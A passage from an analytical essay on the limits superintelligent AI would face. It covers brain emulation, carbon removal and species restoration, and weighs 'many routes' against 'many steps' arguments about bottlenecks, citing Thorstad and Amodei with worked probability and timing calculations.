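| Neurons traced and checked | 104 | 86 billion | about 10^9 |
| Neurons recorded at once in a living brain | thousands at best | 86 billion | at least 10^7 |

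The first three gaps are contingent limits. Dead tissue can be preserved, so microscopes can take as long as they need. Zanichelli and colleagues report that imaging a human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes, a limit set by manufacturing rather than physics. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. At that rate, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. More thinking should help a great deal, because much of the expense is paying people to correct the computer's mistakes. By one estimate, that work makes up over 95 per cent of the cost of mapping mouse brains. If AI did it for free, the total would fall at least twentyfold.

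Recording every neuron in a living brain is harder. Light scatters in tissue, so microscopes can pick out single cells only to a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres in a mouse, and electrodes reach few cells. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that a complete recording of a living human brain will never be possible. This is an expert engineering judgement, and no theorem supports it. To get around this limit, they propose learning from small animals how a brain's structure determines its activity, then applying this to a map of a dead human brain. The proposal is untested, since nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. In the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, the most anyone has recorded at once is roughly half.

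Nobody knows how much detail a brain emulation needs. It might be enough to know which neurons connect, or the state of individual molecules might matter. Partly for this reason, estimates of the computing power required range from 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second. Today's largest supercomputers manage about 10^18, which is a thousand times the lowest estimate but a trillionth of the highest. Even 10^30 is far below the 10^40 that Lloyd considered possible for a kilogram of ordinary matter.

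If some details of a brain could not be recovered, the loss would depend on what people wanted the brain for. A researcher testing drugs for epilepsy could probably use a typical brain that is right on average. Someone who hoped to survive as a copy would need their own memories, and if the preserved tissue no longer held them, no later technology could restore them. Amodei thinks copying a mind into software is almost certainly possible in principle but would probably take longer than the five to ten years he writes about, even with powerful AI.

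### Restoring the climate and its species

Before industry, carbon dioxide made up about 280 parts per million of the air. It now makes up about 425, which is an extra 1,100 billion tonnes. Physics sets a minimum for the energy needed to take it out again:

1. Separating a gas that makes up a fraction x of the air takes at least RT ln(1/x) per mole, where R is the gas constant and T the temperature. For carbon dioxide this is about 19 kilojoules, or 0.44 billion joules per tonne.
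2. For 1,100 billion tonnes, the minimum is 4.8 × 10^20 joules, about ten months of the world's energy use.
3. Real machines need something like 8 billion joules per tonne, which brings the total to about fifteen years of the world's energy use.
4. That is still less than 0.2 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth in one year.

The total might be twice as large, because the oceans and soils would release some of the carbon dioxide they have absorbed. Even then, energy would not rule the project out. Machine capacity is much further from what the project would need. Removing the gas in fifty years would mean taking out 22 billion tonnes a year, at least 10,000 times as much as machines remove now. If automated factories could double their number every year, as in Binder's model, they would close that gap in about fifteen years.

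Other parts of the climate would change more slowly than the air. The deep ocean takes around a thousand years to mix, and snowfall takes thousands of years to rebuild an ice sheet. Reflective particles high in the atmosphere could cool the surface within a year or two, but they would leave the sea as acidic as before. Governments would also have to agree on a temperature, and a faster machine wouldn't remove that obstacle, because a country whose harvests had improved might prefer to keep the warmth.

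For biodiversity, the answer to the first question varies by species. Biologists have read DNA from dodo remains kept in museums. But many of the insects that died out when people cleared forests were never collected, and where no trace survives, the information is permanently lost. A genome isn't always enough to restore a species, either. Young whooping cranes learn their migration route from older birds, so when conservationists founded a new flock, they had to lead the first birds south with a microlight aircraft.

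So a superintelligence could not fully restore pre-industrial biodiversity, but it could still do a great deal for the species that remain. Farming takes up almost half of the world's habitable land, and cheaper ways of making food would free much of it, although growing a 500-year-old oak would still take 500 years. A forest might work just as well as before without one unrecorded beetle, but perhaps not without its main pollinators, unless some related insect could pollinate the same plants.

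### Many routes or many steps

Few people will examine every bottleneck this closely, so most rely on a general expectation. One is that a mind far beyond the human level would find routes that people can't list, so confidence in any contingent limit is misplaced. Comte's mistake supports this view, because he could think of no way to learn what stars are made of, yet one existed.

The opposite expectation is that a project with many necessary steps stops if it gets stuck on any one of them, so some bottleneck is always likely. Thorstad uses this argument against the idea that AI could improve itself very rapidly for a long time. Such improvement needs minerals, factories and electricity as well as better algorithms, and he calls it a strong assumption that AI would overcome every major bottleneck. He compares this to a model of production in which the parts' contributions are multiplied,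 not added, so one bad part can ruin the product.

A small calculation shows what each side assumes. Suppose a project has n necessary steps, each step has m possible routes, and each route works with probability p, independently of all the others. The chance that every route to a given step fails is (1 − p)^m, so the chance that the whole project succeeds is

[1 − (1 − p)^m]^n.

If each route has a 30 per cent chance of working, the results are:

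| Routes per step | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.0006% | practically 0 |
| 5 | 83% | 16% | 0.000001% |
| 10 | 97% | 75% | 6% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 99% | 92% |

With only one route per step, even a ten-step project is very unlikely to succeed. But a project with a hundred steps needs only six or seven more routes per step than a project with ten to have about the same chance of success. If routes really were independent, a mind that could think of dozens for each step would rarely get stuck.

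However, different routes to a goal often fail for the same reason. Physicists have tried many designs for fusion power since the 1950s, and nearly all of them face the same difficulty of keeping extremely hot gas in place for long enough. A government that refused to permit any reactor would also block every design. Suppose each step of a project has an independent 5 per cent chance of meeting an obstacle that blocks every route. The project's chance of success then can't exceed 60 per cent with ten steps, or 0.6 per cent with a hundred, however many routes anyone finds.

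Steps can also succeed together, which weakens the case for pessimism. A project with ten independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, has an 11 per cent chance of succeeding, but that rises to 80 per cent if all ten steps depend on the same thing, such as whether someone can build a cheap and versatile robot.

The many-steps argument also tends to treat a delay as a permanent halt. Thorstad writes in one place that a remaining bottleneck would slow self-improvement and in another that a single one would halt it. His own example supports only the weaker claim, since an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the work speeds up can still become ten times as fast. People can also return to a step they previously failed to solve. If each of ten blocked steps has a 10 per cent chance of being solved each year, the chance that all ten have been solved is 27 per cent after twenty years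 and 95 per cent after fifty.

The many-routes argument has a similar gap, because it doesn't establish when a route would be found or how many resources it would require. A route may exist but require more resources than the aim is worth. The argument also can't apply to necessary limits, or it would imply that perpetual motion machines are possible.

Neither expectation suits every bottleneck. Optimism is sensible for a shortage of some metal, because the workarounds would fail for different reasons and one would probably succeed. It is much less sensible when every workaround needs approval from the same ministry or depends on the same lost genome, since a single obstacle could then block them all.

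### Working around the limits gradually

Amodei takes a position between the two. He expects other factors to heavily limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but expects AI to work around more and more of them over time. He also thinks AI will probably be used to build more powerful AI, but that this will matter less than people might imagine because intelligence has diminishing returns.

Critics object that Amodei gives no reason to expect the workarounds to come slowly. Diminishing returns apply while the other factors stay scarce, and the disagreement is about how long they would stay scarce once machines far cleverer than people tried to change that. The objection is partly fair. Amodei argues that experiments take time and that researchers must repeat them, which rules out instant progress. Some of the slowness he predicts is also a choice, since he assumes that a well-behaved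 AI system would respect laws and people's habits, and he suspects that the pace he describes is already close to the most that society could absorb without extreme turbulence. But none of this shows that working around a limit would take ten years rather than two.

Suppose an aim needs ten workarounds, one after another, and the first takes four years. If each takes four years, the total is forty years. If each takes half as long as the one before, the total is less than eight years. If the times halve in the same way but none can fall below one year, because of an experiment that nobody can speed up, the total is fourteen years. Both sides could accept this arithmetic and still disagree about the minimum time per workaround.

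That minimum depends largely on how quickly someone can check that a workaround works. Programmers can test a new program in seconds, but checking a blood marker for ageing means waiting to see how long people live, which is the delay the marker is supposed to avoid. Amodei's gradual picture is therefore convincing for ageing, but less so for mapping a dead brain, where anyone who doubts the path of a neuron can look at the images again.
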